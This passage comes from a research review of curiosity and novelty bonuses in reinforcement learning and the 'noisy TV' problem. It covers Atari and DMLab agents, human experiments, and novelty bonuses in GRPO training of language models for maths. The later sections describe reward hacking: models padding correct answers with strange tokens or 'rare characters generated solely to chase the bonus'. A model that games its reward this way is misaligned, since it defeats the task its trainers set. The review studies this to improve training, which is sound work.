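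3. The program joins the match and the surprise into one list and feeds it to an autoencoder, which is a network trained to reproduce its own input. The autoencoder carries over from one episode to the next.
4. The bonus is the distance between what went into the autoencoder and what came out.

The agent therefore soon gets little bonus for a large error that keeps recurring. The short-term memory handles repeats within an episode, and the autoencoder handles patterns that recur throughout training. In a different task, where the agent must dodge moving obstacles, it barely learned when Le and colleagues removed either part.

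White noise is harder, since no two images match. Le and colleagues conjecture that the autoencoder learns to reproduce such surprises almost unchanged, which keeps the bonus low. Copying alone can't fully explain the result, because the autoencoder passes its input through a layer of only 32 units, too few to copy an arbitrary list of about a thousand numbers. It could work if the surprises that noise produces differ from one another in only a few ways, which is plausible because a frozen network may well give similar outputs for different screens of static. Le and colleagues also prove that each number in the surprise varies no more than the quantity the predictor was trained to match, which should make surprises easier to learn than raw observations.

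The researchers tried a simpler version that sorted surprises into bins and gave a count-based bonus for each bin. It did much worse than the autoencoder, even after they tuned its weight. They think this is because a fixed counting scheme keeps treating white noise as new.

The memory reduced the agent's attraction to noise but did not remove it. Le and colleagues compared the bonus at seven moments in an episode: two with noise on the screen, three facing ordinary walls and two with the red box in view. Both methods gave the highest bonus to noise. With the memory, the bonus for noise was lower and the bonus for the box was higher. The lead over the agent without a bonus, 0.9 against 0.85, is small for five runs, and Le and colleagues made the environment themselves.

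### People beside fifty random pictures

Psychologists can use almost the same design to test whether people fall into the same trap. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked participants to click through a network of 61 pictures. Three were goals. Each of the others had three disks beneath it, and clicking a disk led to another picture.

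Six pictures formed the path to the goals, and two were traps whose only exit led back to the start. At the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to the noisy distraction, a region of 50 pictures that gave no reward. At each of these pictures, one disk always returned the participant to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random.

The participants had to find a goal five times. They knew that the three goal pictures were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs and that their payments would add up. They didn't know that the path led to the same goal practically every time; the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million. Modirshanechi and colleagues assigned the values at random, so some people found the 2-franc goal first and had reason to hope for more, while others found the 4-franc goal first and had no reason to.

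The researchers recruited 63 people through the website of a Swiss university and analysed data from 57. During the first search, participants learned to avoid the traps and spent more and more of their time in the random region. In the next four searches, the less their goal was worth, the longer they took to return to it and the more time they spent among the random pictures. The 21 people in the 2-franc group showed no sign of tiring. Their searches stayed about the same length from the second to the fifth, with moderate statistical support for no trend. Some of the 17 people in the 4-franc group kept visiting the random region, although they had already found the best reward on offer.

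Getting lost does not explain this. Afterwards the participants drew a map of the network from memory, and 30 of the 57 reproduced the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal. Each link on that path appeared in at least three quarters of the maps.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four learning models to the clicks. In all four, the agent pursued the money. One model added a bonus for novelty (pictures the participant had rarely seen), another for surprise (transitions the participant could not have predicted), and a third for information gain (how much a transition changed the participant's estimate of how the network was connected). The fourth had no bonus. They fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the remaining third. The novelty model predicted best, both overall and within each payment group, and the information gain model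 came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of clicks in the first search and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

The novelty bonus in this model accounts for a lasting attraction because it is −log of the *share* of all visits that a picture has received. With natural logarithms, a picture with 1% of the visits has a bonus of 4.6 and one with 10% has a bonus of 2.3, however many visits there are in total. A bonus based on the number of visits to each picture should instead fade as visits accumulate. The 50 random pictures split their visits among themselves, so each keeps a small share and a high bonus.

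The distraction hardly captured anyone, if capture means losing task reward. Everyone in the analysis found the goal five times and earned the full amount, and clicking cost them no money, so they lost only time. Spending that time was partly sensible for the 2-franc group, who knew that better rewards existed but could not know that these were practically out of reach. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that it was economically rational for this group to keep searching, and object only to how much of the search took place in the random region. The 4-franc group gives cleaner evidence of attraction to noise, which was weaker there and appeared in only some people.

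The attraction lasted as long as the experiment did, which was five searches in one session. Fifty searches might have ended it.

Modirshanechi and colleagues' rule for excluding participants may also have hidden the strongest cases of capture. They excluded two people who did not finish and four more who took over three times their group's average number of clicks in the later searches. They interpreted the extra clicks as inattention, but the distraction could equally have captured these four participants, three of whom were in the 4-franc group.

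The design also pushed people towards the random region. Whichever disk a participant chose first at the fourth picture became the one that led there, so everyone entered at least once. The region held 50 of the 58 pictures that were not goals, which left little else to explore. The experiment therefore shows what people do when almost all the novelty is in a useless place, but not how often that happens in everyday life. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare it to endless scrolling on social media, though they did not test the comparison. They also say that their models, which have about 30 adjustable parameters, summarize the data and may not match the actual mental process.

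Novelty had already done best in *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers in which every click had a fixed result. Participants knew that a reward existed and had to find it, and visiting unfamiliar places is a natural way to do that. The researchers suggest that seeking uncertainty might have made more sense if the task had been to draw the most accurate map.

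### People choosing what to learn

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave people a task of that second sort, in which there was something to learn but nothing to find. They analysed data from 382 online participants. On each trial, the participant picked one of four families of cartoon monsters, met one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned whether the guess was right. In three families, the preferred food followed a rule, and the rules increased in difficulty from family to family. In the fourth, the preferred food was random every time, so nobody could learn it.

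After 15 compulsory trials with each family, participants had 250 free choices. One group of 186 could choose as they liked. The other group, 196 people, had instructions to learn as much as possible about all four families and knew that a test would follow. Everyone received one dollar regardless of performance. The share of free choices that went to each family was as follows:

| Family | Free to choose | Told to learn for a test |
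|---|---|---|
| Easiest rule | 33.0% | 20.6% |
| Second rule | 21.4% | 19.3% |
| Hardest rule | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| Random, no rule | 23.4% | 36.9% |

People who were free to choose gave the random family about a quarter of their trials, as they would have if they chose blindly. Those told to learn gave it about 92 of 250 trials, more than a third. The instruction made people more vulnerable to noise, presumably because the family they were worst at seemed to need the most work, a mistake that agents with a prediction-error bonus also make.

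Ten and colleagues modelled each person's choices using the percentage correct over the last 15 guesses on a family and learning progress, the difference in percentage correct between the earlier and later of those guesses. A model with both measures fitted better than a model with either alone, and it was the best-fitting model for 71% of the people studying for the test and 74% of the others.

Ten and colleagues then compared people whose choices mainly followed progress with people who mainly sought out low scores. Both groups preferred harder families, but the progress followers spent less time on the random one, and 64% of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the other group. The researchers conclude that sensitivity to progress steers people away from what they cannot learn.

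The evidence for that is good but indirect. The researchers sorted people into the two types by fitting the model to their choices, then compared the results of those same choices. They did not assign anyone to follow progress. In both groups, the weight on learning progress averaged close to zero and varied widely between individuals, so the model's success does not mean that most people went after progress.

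Progress over 15 guesses is a noisy signal as well. If the two parts are seven and eight guesses long, luck alone makes the difference between them vary by about 26 percentage points (one standard deviation) on a family where every guess is a coin flip, so people will often seem to be improving on the random family. *The Curious U*, a theoretical paper on curiosity, points out that there is no one agreed way to calculate learning progress. Support for one version therefore does not necessarily extend to the others. Still, a separate experiment gave similar evidence. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) let people move freely between environments with learnable but noisy sequences. People stayed longer where they were learning faster, and chose where to go next partly by expected progress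 and partly by how new the place looked.

These results conflict with the picture experiment less than they seem to. Modirshanechi and colleagues' novelty model beat information gain, a category in which they include measures of progress, but the people they tested were looking for money among dozens of unfamiliar pictures. The monster task had only four families, and everyone had met each one 15 times before the free choices began, so little novelty remained.

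It is also unclear how long people would have kept choosing the random family. Those studying for the test preferred it through all 250 trials, and among people who sought out low scores the preference grew after about trial 80. By then many had probably mastered the easier rules, so the random family would have been the one they were worst at. Participants could not stop early and had nothing better to do with their remaining trials, so by choosing the random family they gave up only practice on the other three.

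## Have agents been captured when nobody planted a distraction?

Researchers who plant a television in a maze also decide how tempting it is, so evidence of capture outside such tests has to come from environments built for other purposes. In the first large study of that kind, Burda and colleagues trained agents on the bonus alone in 48 Atari games and saw no attraction to noise.

### Why curious agents score points

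The agents saw neither the game score nor a signal that a game had ended, yet they beat random play in 75% of the games when using inverse-dynamics features and in 70% when using random features. For most of training the shares were 71% and 67%. An agent whose curiosity had no connection with the score would presumably beat random play in about half the games, so curiosity does tend to go with higher scores. But random play is a low standard, and the curious agents failed to beat it in about a quarter of the games.

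Burda and colleagues suggest that an agent seeking novelty also collects points because designers of good games lead the player from one new thing to the next and give points along the way. In Breakout, for example, the player scores by knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball. As bricks disappear, the pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so the bonus rises with the score. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so the agent learns to keep the ball in play.

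The explanation fits Montezuma's Revenge too. When Burda and colleagues ran random network distillation on the game without any task reward, the agents picked up keys because keys open doors to new rooms. Picking up keys also scores points, and in the best setting, four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700. But the agents did not score well consistently, because repeating a pick-up soon stopped earning a bonus.

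Perhaps no agent was drawn to noise simply because the games had little of it. An Atari game normally responds in the same way to the same moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposed adding randomness through "sticky actions", where the game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action. *See, Hear, Explore* (2020), which bases its bonus on associations between sounds and images, used games like those in the 48-game study and got similar results when it repeated the test with sticky actions at a probability of 0.25. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found the opposite on several randomised games without task reward, where only its own method learned. Both papers were promoting a new bonus, so neither settles whether the 70% to 75% would hold up in noisier games.

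### Atlantis, Ice Hockey and Pong

In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the purely curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues say this happens when the score has little to do with what the agent explores, or when the agent explores inefficiently. Neither game is a clear case of capture, because the agents had no task reward in training and so never had to choose between the score and the bonus.

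The bonus seems to do much less harm when agents are also rewarded for the game score. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the game score plus a bonus in 60 Atari games. In Atlantis, the agent with a prediction-error bonus on inverse-dynamics features averaged about 743,000 points, 12% less than the 844,000 of an agent with no bonus. In Ice Hockey, their scores were close, at −1.4 with the bonus and −1.0 without it.

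Two-player Pong had no usable task reward either. Burda and colleagues let curious agents control both paddles and measured the length of the games instead of the score, since one side's point is the other side's loss. The rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the Atari emulator. After a certain number of steps, the emulator began cycling randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agents' actions, and the policy collapsed. The random colours were an accidental noisy TV, but there is no evidence that the agents prolonged their rallies to reach it.

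Learning to return the ball without a teacher is a useful by-product of curiosity, and in this setting it did no harm. In ordinary Pong against the computer, though, curiosity is a problem for a designer who wants the agent to win. Games kept getting longer after the score had levelled off, which Burda and colleagues interpreted as the agent maximising the number of bounces instead of its points.

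### Firing at walls in DMLab

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) compared their new bonus with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the prediction-error bonus with inverse-dynamics features. They ran the comparison in DMLab, a simulator that generates three-dimensional mazes for research. Each attempt lasted two minutes, in a maze with a new layout and new wall textures. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and restarted from a random place.

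One of the nine actions fires a laser-like gadget that is standard in DMLab but useless for finding the goal. In the harder mazes, the agent with the prediction-error bonus learned to fire at the walls until it ran out of ammunition. Savinov and Lillicrap explain that the result of a shot should be predictable in theory, but only with more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. The noise therefore came from a weak model rather than real randomness. Inverse-dynamics features could not filter it out, because the agent's own action triggers it.

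The cost depends on the comparison. These are averages over 30 runs:

| Test | No bonus | Prediction-error bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Points, goal sometimes in the starting room | 27.0 | 23.8 |
| Points, goal never in the starting room | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| Points, maze with doors | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Area covered, no task reward | 191 | 72 |
| Area covered, no task reward and no firing | 217 | 87 |

In the two mazes where the agent was seen firing, it still scored higher than the agent without a bonus. The first lead is well within the spread between runs. The second is clear, but it only means reaching the goal in about one attempt in four instead of one in seven. Agents given Savinov and colleagues' own bonus, which rewards observations that take many steps to reach from those in memory, explored better. They scored between 24.7 and 40.5, depending on the version, in the maze where the firing agent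 scored 11.2. The firing agent was therefore missing goals it could have reached, which counts as partial capture.

Without a task reward, the firing became more prominent. The agent covered more ground early in training, then less and less, and ended up covering less than half as much as an agent that received no reward. When Savinov and colleagues removed the firing action, the result was nearly as bad. Based on the videos, they suspect that the agent stayed close to the walls because a small movement there changes the view the most.

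The researchers had a motive to show a rival method's weaknesses. Still, they used the standard set of actions and first checked that their copy of the method reproduced its published results in another maze. They trained for a fixed 20 million steps, so how long the firing would have lasted is unknown.

### Two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge

The clearest unplanned capture happened to an agent that Burda and colleagues trained only for comparison. To find out how much of random network distillation's success came from its prediction task, they changed only that task and had the predictor forecast the random features of the next frame, as in the maze with the television. The agent learned from both the task reward and the bonus, in games with sticky actions.

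In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent without a bonus and 8,152 for one using random network distillation. Burda and colleagues observed the behaviour at convergence, so it counts as lasting capture.

Sticky actions caused the noise. When the agent stands at the edge of a room, one repeated step can carry it into the next room, and the model can't predict whether the repeat will happen. If the chance of a repeat is 0.25 and the features of the two rooms lie a distance d apart, the best possible forecast is a weighted average of the two rooms, with an average squared error of 0.25 × 0.75 × d², or about 0.19d². Two rooms look very different, so d is large and the agent keeps earning a substantial bonus at every doorway indefinitely. Inside a room, a repeated step changes the picture far less.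 Random network distillation avoids this problem because both rooms soon become familiar.

Sticky actions are meant to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, not to distract them. But they made ordinary doorways distracting in much the same way as the television with a remote control.

Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in two other games. In Private Eye, the captured agent averaged 33 points, against 105 without a bonus and 8,666 with random network distillation. In Pitfall!, no agent found any positive reward, so the captured agent missed none that the others found. The paper is inconsistent about which type of network the captured agent used, so the scores may not be fully comparable, but that would not explain the movement between the rooms.

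### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues trained an agent on both the task reward and a random network distillation bonus. Once it had collected every reward it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They call this behavior "dancing with skulls". Something similar happened in Pitfall!.

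Burda and colleagues suggest that prediction error stays high in dangerous states because they are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. Their plot of the bonus during one successful episode fits this, with eight of the labelled spikes marking narrow escapes from an enemy and four marking the loss of a life. Dividing the bonus by how much its returns vary may add to the effect, because it partly restores the size of the remaining bonus as errors shrink everywhere.

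On the available evidence, the dancing is harmless. The agent began dancing after it had collected the points it knew how to get, and its average score of 8,152 was more than three times the average of the agent without a bonus and well above the human average of 4,753. The habit would be more harmful in an agent that still had points to lose by dying.

Dancing could also have used up time in which the agent might have found something new, but no experiment measured that. Burda and colleagues give a different reason why the agent rarely finishes the first level. It has to save two keys for the last two doors, but it earns an immediate reward for using them on nearer ones, and the bonus for saving them is too small to make up the difference.

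### What bonuses do to games that don't need them

All these cases come from researchers who watched particular agents. Ali Taïga and colleagues instead compared bonuses across the whole Atari suite. They added four bonuses in turn to one learning algorithm, Rainbow: random network distillation, the inverse-dynamics prediction error, and pseudo-counts from two density models, the original simple one and PixelCNN. The baseline was Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time (here 1%, after an initial period) and otherwise the action it estimates to be best. Each agent played 200 million frames with sticky actions, and the main results average five runs.

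Researchers tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as was usual in the field, and every bonus helped there. In the other hard games the bonuses made no visible difference, except in Gravitar, where all four hurt performance. In easy games, where random actions are enough to find points, random network distillation and the inverse-dynamics bonus usually matched the baseline. The simple pseudo-count did worse in four of the five games traditionally used for tuning. Over all 60 games, losses in some roughly offset gains in others.

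The final scores below come from games with unusually large gaps:

| Game | No bonus | Random network distillation | Pseudo-count, simple model | Pseudo-count, PixelCNN | Inverse-dynamics error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 15,470 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 |
| Up N Down | 38,976 | 22,559 | 14,959 | 21,800 | 24,751 |
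| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 2,675 | 12,133 | 12,396 | 11,595 |
| Enduro | 2,153 | 2,176 | 2,185 | 2,171 | 32 |
| Elevator Action | 75,946 | 76,118 | 0 | 67,752 | 75,606 |

The worst failures developed differently. In Chopper Command, the agent with random network distillation made little progress, scoring 2,087 points after 50 million frames and 2,675 after 200 million, while the baseline's score doubled. In Enduro, the agent with the inverse-dynamics bonus learned the game, but its average score then fell from 1,683 after 50 million frames to 238 after 100 million and 32 at the end.

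The Enduro collapse would make sense if the agent had found something that rewarded it more than the game did. But a low score can have other causes, such as unstable training, and Ali Taïga and colleagues report scores, not what the agents were doing. A bonus can also fail without attracting the agent to anything in particular. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), an early test of a prediction-error bonus on 14 Atari games, found that the bonus lowered the score in Q\*bert. The model could not adapt quickly to a dramatic change in the game, so almost every state earned nearly the same bonus, which gave the agent almost no direction.

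Tuning does not seem to be the main cause. Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the bonuses on five easy games, and scores rose in those games but not in other easy ones. Training for a billion frames did not change the overall result either. On the hard games, the extra time helped only random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already do part of what a bonus does, because it replays important experiences more often.

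One alternative, Noisy Networks, did better across the suite. It adds adjustable randomness to the weights of the agent's network and uses no bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, attributes the method's consistency to optimising the true game reward rather than a proxy.

A bonus can mildly capture an agent even when there is no noise and the bonus measures novelty perfectly. Savinov and colleagues gave one DMLab agent a bonus for each new patch of floor, calculated from its true position on the map. In a task with frequent rewards, where the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, it averaged 8.97, compared with 9.41 without a bonus. The gap is small but about ten times the spread between runs. In the videos, the agent sometimes ran around too much and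 missed some of the good objects.

### How common is capture?

Case reports can establish that capture happens in standard environments, and how, but not how often, because nobody recorded how many agents the researchers watched without seeing anything odd. The reports are also a skewed sample, since DMLab and the two rooms both come from papers that introduced a competing bonus and aimed to outperform the captured agent.

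Tuning skews the evidence the other way. In Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-prediction agent that Burda and colleagues trained got stuck between two rooms and scored far less than an agent with no bonus. In the same game, also with sticky actions, the inverse-dynamics agent of Ali Taïga and colleagues scored more than three times its baseline. The two agents differed in their features and learning algorithm, but Ali Taïga and colleagues had also tried many bonus weights on that game and kept the best one. Such a search discards any weight at which the agent is captured, so the published result is one where capture did little damage.

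Their full set of scores gives a rough estimate of how often a bonus severely lowers an agent's score. The agent without a bonus scored above zero in 55 of the 60 games, which gives 220 combinations of game and bonus to compare. In eight of these, or about 4%, the agent with the bonus scored less than half as much as the agent without one. It scored more than twice as much in four, all in Montezuma's Revenge.

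The eight are unconfirmed candidates for severe capture, and the count would miss milder capture. The count also applies only to Atari games with sticky actions and a bonus weight chosen for Montezuma's Revenge. In the DMLab mazes, where the agent could press a button to produce unpredictable pictures, the prediction-error bonus usually led to capture.

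## What do novelty bonuses do when language models are trained with them?

Since 2025, researchers have also added novelty bonuses to the training of large language models, mostly to make them better at mathematics. These bonuses reward novelty in the text that the model itself writes.

### From rooms to responses

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, the policy is the model, and an episode is one response. When a response to a maths problem is complete, a program checks the final answer and gives the task reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

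Most of the methods below build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same problem, often eight. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses are right, the advantage is about 1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the other six. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

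In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe how a model narrows to a few ways of reasoning on easy problems and has no signal to learn from on hard ones. A novelty bonus might help with both.

Novelty is harder to define for text than for rooms. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried a count-based bonus. They summarised each response as a list of numbers, sorted the lists into buckets and based the bonus on each bucket's count. Most responses landed in the same bucket or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

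### A bonus for improbable text

Their replacement, Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), uses the probability that the model itself gave to each token it wrote. For a response of T tokens, the novelty score is

B = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token)

and the reward that goes into GRPO is

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α·B)

Here r is the task reward, which Dai and colleagues take to be +1 or −1 in their analysis. They set κ = 3 and α = 1, so the bonus cannot exceed a third of the task reward's size. A response whose tokens had a typical probability of 0.8 has a score of 0.22 and receives all of it as a bonus. The cap applies below a typical probability of about 0.72, so less probable text earns no additional bonus. With ω = 1, the total reward is between 1 and 1.33 for a right answer and between −1 and −0.67 for a wrong one, so novelty cannot make a wrong answer earn more than a right one.

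The weight ω follows a "staircase" schedule, staying high early in training and then dropping abruptly. Dai and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base for 300 steps and tested it on four sets of competition-style maths problems. Average accuracy was 48.2% with plain GRPO and 50.6% with the staircase bonus. Two smoother schedules gave 48.7% and 49.7%, and a constant weight gave 48.2%, the same as plain GRPO. They don't report the spread between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

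Even with the cap, the formula can reward a wrong answer for being unusual. Suppose all eight responses are wrong, seven earn the same bonus, and the eighth is odder and earns slightly more. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies the difference and gives the odd response an advantage of about 2.65, the same as a single right answer would get among seven wrong ones. Dai and colleagues' proof allows for cases like this, where a wrong answer becomes more likely because it was more surprising than another wrong answer. They don't report how often this happened.

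### Counting with coin flips

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to count visits to a state without buckets. Each time a state turns up, the program flips 20 coins, scores each flip +1 or −1, and trains a second network to output the results for that state. Because the flips are random, the network's best output for each coin is the average of all its flips for that state. After one visit, each average is ±1 and its square is 1. After n visits, the flips have partly cancelled out, and the mean square of the 20 averages is about 1/n. The program can therefore estimate the inverse of the count from the network's output.

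The bonus for a response of l tokens is

B = √((1/l) × Σ 1/N)

where N is the estimated count and the sum covers only the tokens that pass three filters. The program then compares B with the rest of the group, sets it to zero if it is below average, multiplies it by a weight γ and adds it to the advantage. A cap stops the bonus from raising a right answer's advantage by more than half, or from removing more than half of a wrong answer's penalty. If every response is wrong, all the advantages are 0 and so is the cap. This closes the gap in CDE, but it also means that the bonus does nothing on the hardest problems, where exploration would be most useful.

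For GRPO, γ rises to 0.4 over the first 10 steps, then declines along a cosine curve towards 0.04 at step 200. The maths runs stopped at step 120, when γ was still about 0.18 by this formula, so these models never trained without a bonus.

On six maths tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.5% with plain GRPO and 42.2% with the bonus. Plain GRPO reached only 41.0% after 260 steps, so extra training doesn't explain the gain. In a second task, writing database queries, accuracy on a test set unlike the training data rose from 74.7% to 78.0% with the bonus.

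### Only wrong answers, or only right ones

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, adapted random network distillation. Scoring every partial response, as one would score every frame of a game, severely damaged performance, partly because short beginnings occur in every response and long ones in few. They score the complete response once instead. The bonus is the predictor's error divided by a running standard deviation, and only wrong answers receive it. The program adds it after computing the advantage:

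new advantage = old advantage + bonus (if the answer is wrong)

This formula has no weight or schedule for the bonus, which fades only as the predictor learns and as the model makes fewer mistakes. In the group with two right answers out of eight, a wrong response with a bonus above 0.58 gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. Gao and colleagues intend this because it keeps the model trying unfamiliar approaches when it has no right answer to learn from.

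They tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation that produces a target result. In the harder, four-number version, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 38.7% over five runs with plain GRPO and 47.4% with the bonus, with a spread of about 5 points across runs. They also report a 22% relative gain on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where the model's correct first answers rose from 9 to 11.

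Hu and colleagues do the reverse and give the bonus only to correct answers, since otherwise the model might learn to fail in varied ways. The bonus is one minus the similarity between a response and the most similar earlier response to the same problem. If every response in a group is correct, the task reward doesn't distinguish between them, so novelty alone determines what the model learns from that problem.

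| Study | What earns the bonus | Which responses | Accuracy without and with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Improbable text | All, with a cap | 48.2% and 50.6% (four maths tests) |
| Zhang and colleagues | States with low counts | All, with a cap | 40.5% and 42.2% (six maths tests) |
| Gao and colleagues | Text the predictor copies badly | Wrong only | 38.7% and 47.4% (Countdown, four numbers) |
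| Hu and colleagues | Text unlike earlier responses | Right only | 47.1% and 51.1% (six maths tests) |

The models and tests differ, so the size of the gains doesn't show which bonus is best. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists six bonuses of this general kind and notes that nobody has compared them on a shared benchmark.

### A model that can write its own noise

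In a maths exercise, nothing outside the model is random, since adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. But the model picks its tokens at random, and it can write anything. A model such as Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10¹⁰² different strings of 20 tokens, so a random string is practically certain to be new. The model is like Le and colleagues' maze agent, which could watch television from anywhere and never saw the same picture twice.

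Without a cap, CDE would give a bonus of about 11.8 per token to text drawn uniformly at random from that vocabulary, compared with 0.22 for the fairly predictable response above. Dai and colleagues warn that the model might learn to write improbable, low-quality text. The survey makes the same criticism of bonuses that score single tokens. In maths, a model that wrote only gibberish would lose the reward for a right answer, which is far larger than the capped bonus. But the model could add a few strange words that don't change the answer without losing that reward. Giving the bonus only for right answers doesn't prevent this, because the program checks the answer and not the reasoning.

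CDE's score also differs from ordinary surprise in a way that affects how long the bonus lasts. Average surprisal is normally entropy plus a penalty for what the model has yet to learn. In CDE the same model writes the text and supplies the probabilities, so the penalty is always zero. Leaving aside the cap and the differing lengths of responses, the average bonus is the entropy of the model's own writing. It shrinks only if the writing becomes more predictable, which the bonus discourages. This would explain why the schedule matters so much. With a constant weight, the entropy kept fluctuating and training failed to settle, while the staircase schedule was steadier.

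For a single response, CDE still differs from a standard entropy bonus because it depends on the tokens the model actually chose, so a confident wrong answer gets a smaller bonus than a less confident one. Under plain GRPO, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. With the CDE bonus, it stayed more confident in its right answers throughout training.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring a drift into odd text. One of their three filters removes the bonus from material that has nothing to do with the problem, including pointless repetition, needless computer code and "rare characters generated solely to chase the bonus". When they switched this filter off, average accuracy fell from 42.2% to 38.9%, below the 40.5% of plain GRPO. The chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts fell from 67.4% to 63.8%, also below plain GRPO's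 65.8%. They removed only this filter, so the cap and the declining weight were apparently not enough to keep the bonus from doing harm.

They don't say how much of the text was odd, though, or whether odd text became more common during training. The filter also depends on someone recognising the irrelevant material in advance. For maths, it excludes all Python code, which the counting network had scored as highly novel.

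Gao and colleagues observed a milder change. On Countdown, responses grew longer with the bonus and stayed longer than under plain GRPO. They interpreted this as more complex reasoning, and accuracy rose. But they also found that wrong responses tend to be longer than right ones, and only wrong responses received the bonus, so it may have favoured length itself.

None of the four studies tests for capture. A test would need to record how much bonus the model collects and how readable its text is, over a run long enough to show whether the model recovers. In the two failures, CDE with a constant weight and the coin-flip method without its filter, the bonus either had no benefit or lowered accuracy by a point or two, in runs of 300 and about 120 steps. Either partial capture or unstable training could produce these results.

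### Is this curiosity?

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) objects to the name "curiosity". Its co-authors include Schmidhuber, who proposed the original prediction-error bonus. They argue that a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions during the episode, choose actions for what they will teach it, and keep what it learned after the text drops out of its working context. In their view, an agent that also decides what to investigate is curious in a fuller, open-ended sense.

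Their example is two agents studying a new material. The first thinks up varied hypotheses and tests them in any order. The second works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, runs the experiment that would best tell the hypotheses apart, and then revises them. Both produce variety, but only the second is curious in their sense.

CDE fails the first requirement, they say, because improbability is a property of the model's own output. Rewarding it encourages varied text, whether or not the model learns anything about the world. They accept that variety is useful and can help a model get unstuck. The entropy calculation supports their objection, since the average CDE bonus contains no term for what is left to learn.

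Zhang and colleagues have not answered the paper directly, but their work contains a reply. They point out that in a self-contained task such as maths there is no outside world to predict, so the model is "its own perfectly known world model". The only uncertainty left is which lines of reasoning will earn the task reward. A low count is a rough measure of that uncertainty, so on this view the bonus targets it.

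A less-noticed part of CDE fits this reply better than the part Amayuelas and colleagues criticise. Dai and colleagues also trained models with several value functions, each learning from a different sample of the responses, and gave a bonus where their estimates disagreed. These estimates predict what the answer checker will do, which the model doesn't control. The disagreement fell steadily during training and was larger on unfamiliar questions than on the training problems, as expected of reducible uncertainty. With 16 value functions, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6%, and the bonus's weight didn't need to be reduced over time.

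Even this bonus does not meet the requirement to learn during the episode. The value functions improve between training steps, and the model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Amayuelas and colleagues hold that learning from an earlier training run differs from revising a prediction in response to what has just happened. Whether the bonus still counts as "curiosity" is partly a matter of definition. The difference matters more in practice for models that use tools, browse the web or run experiments, because Zhang and colleagues' assumption of a fully known world no longer holds.

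Rewarding novelty in the environment would bring back the original problem, because the environment can also be noisy. In WorldLLM, which Amayuelas and colleagues cite as an example, a language model writes hypotheses about its environment, and the agent's reward depends on how well those hypotheses predict what happens. Rewarding plain prediction error worked best. A reward based on learning progress, which should resist noise, did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

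## Which changes to the bonus stop the attraction to noise, and what do they leave?

Learning progress, which did badly in WorldLLM, is also the oldest proposed fix for the noisy-TV problem. Later fixes reward the agent for gaining information, subtract the noise a model predicts, account for the noise after the fact, or give no bonus for anything the agent can reach in a few steps. Each protects the agent from some kinds of noise, but none depends on whether what the agent learns is useful for its task.

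### Rewarding improvement instead of error

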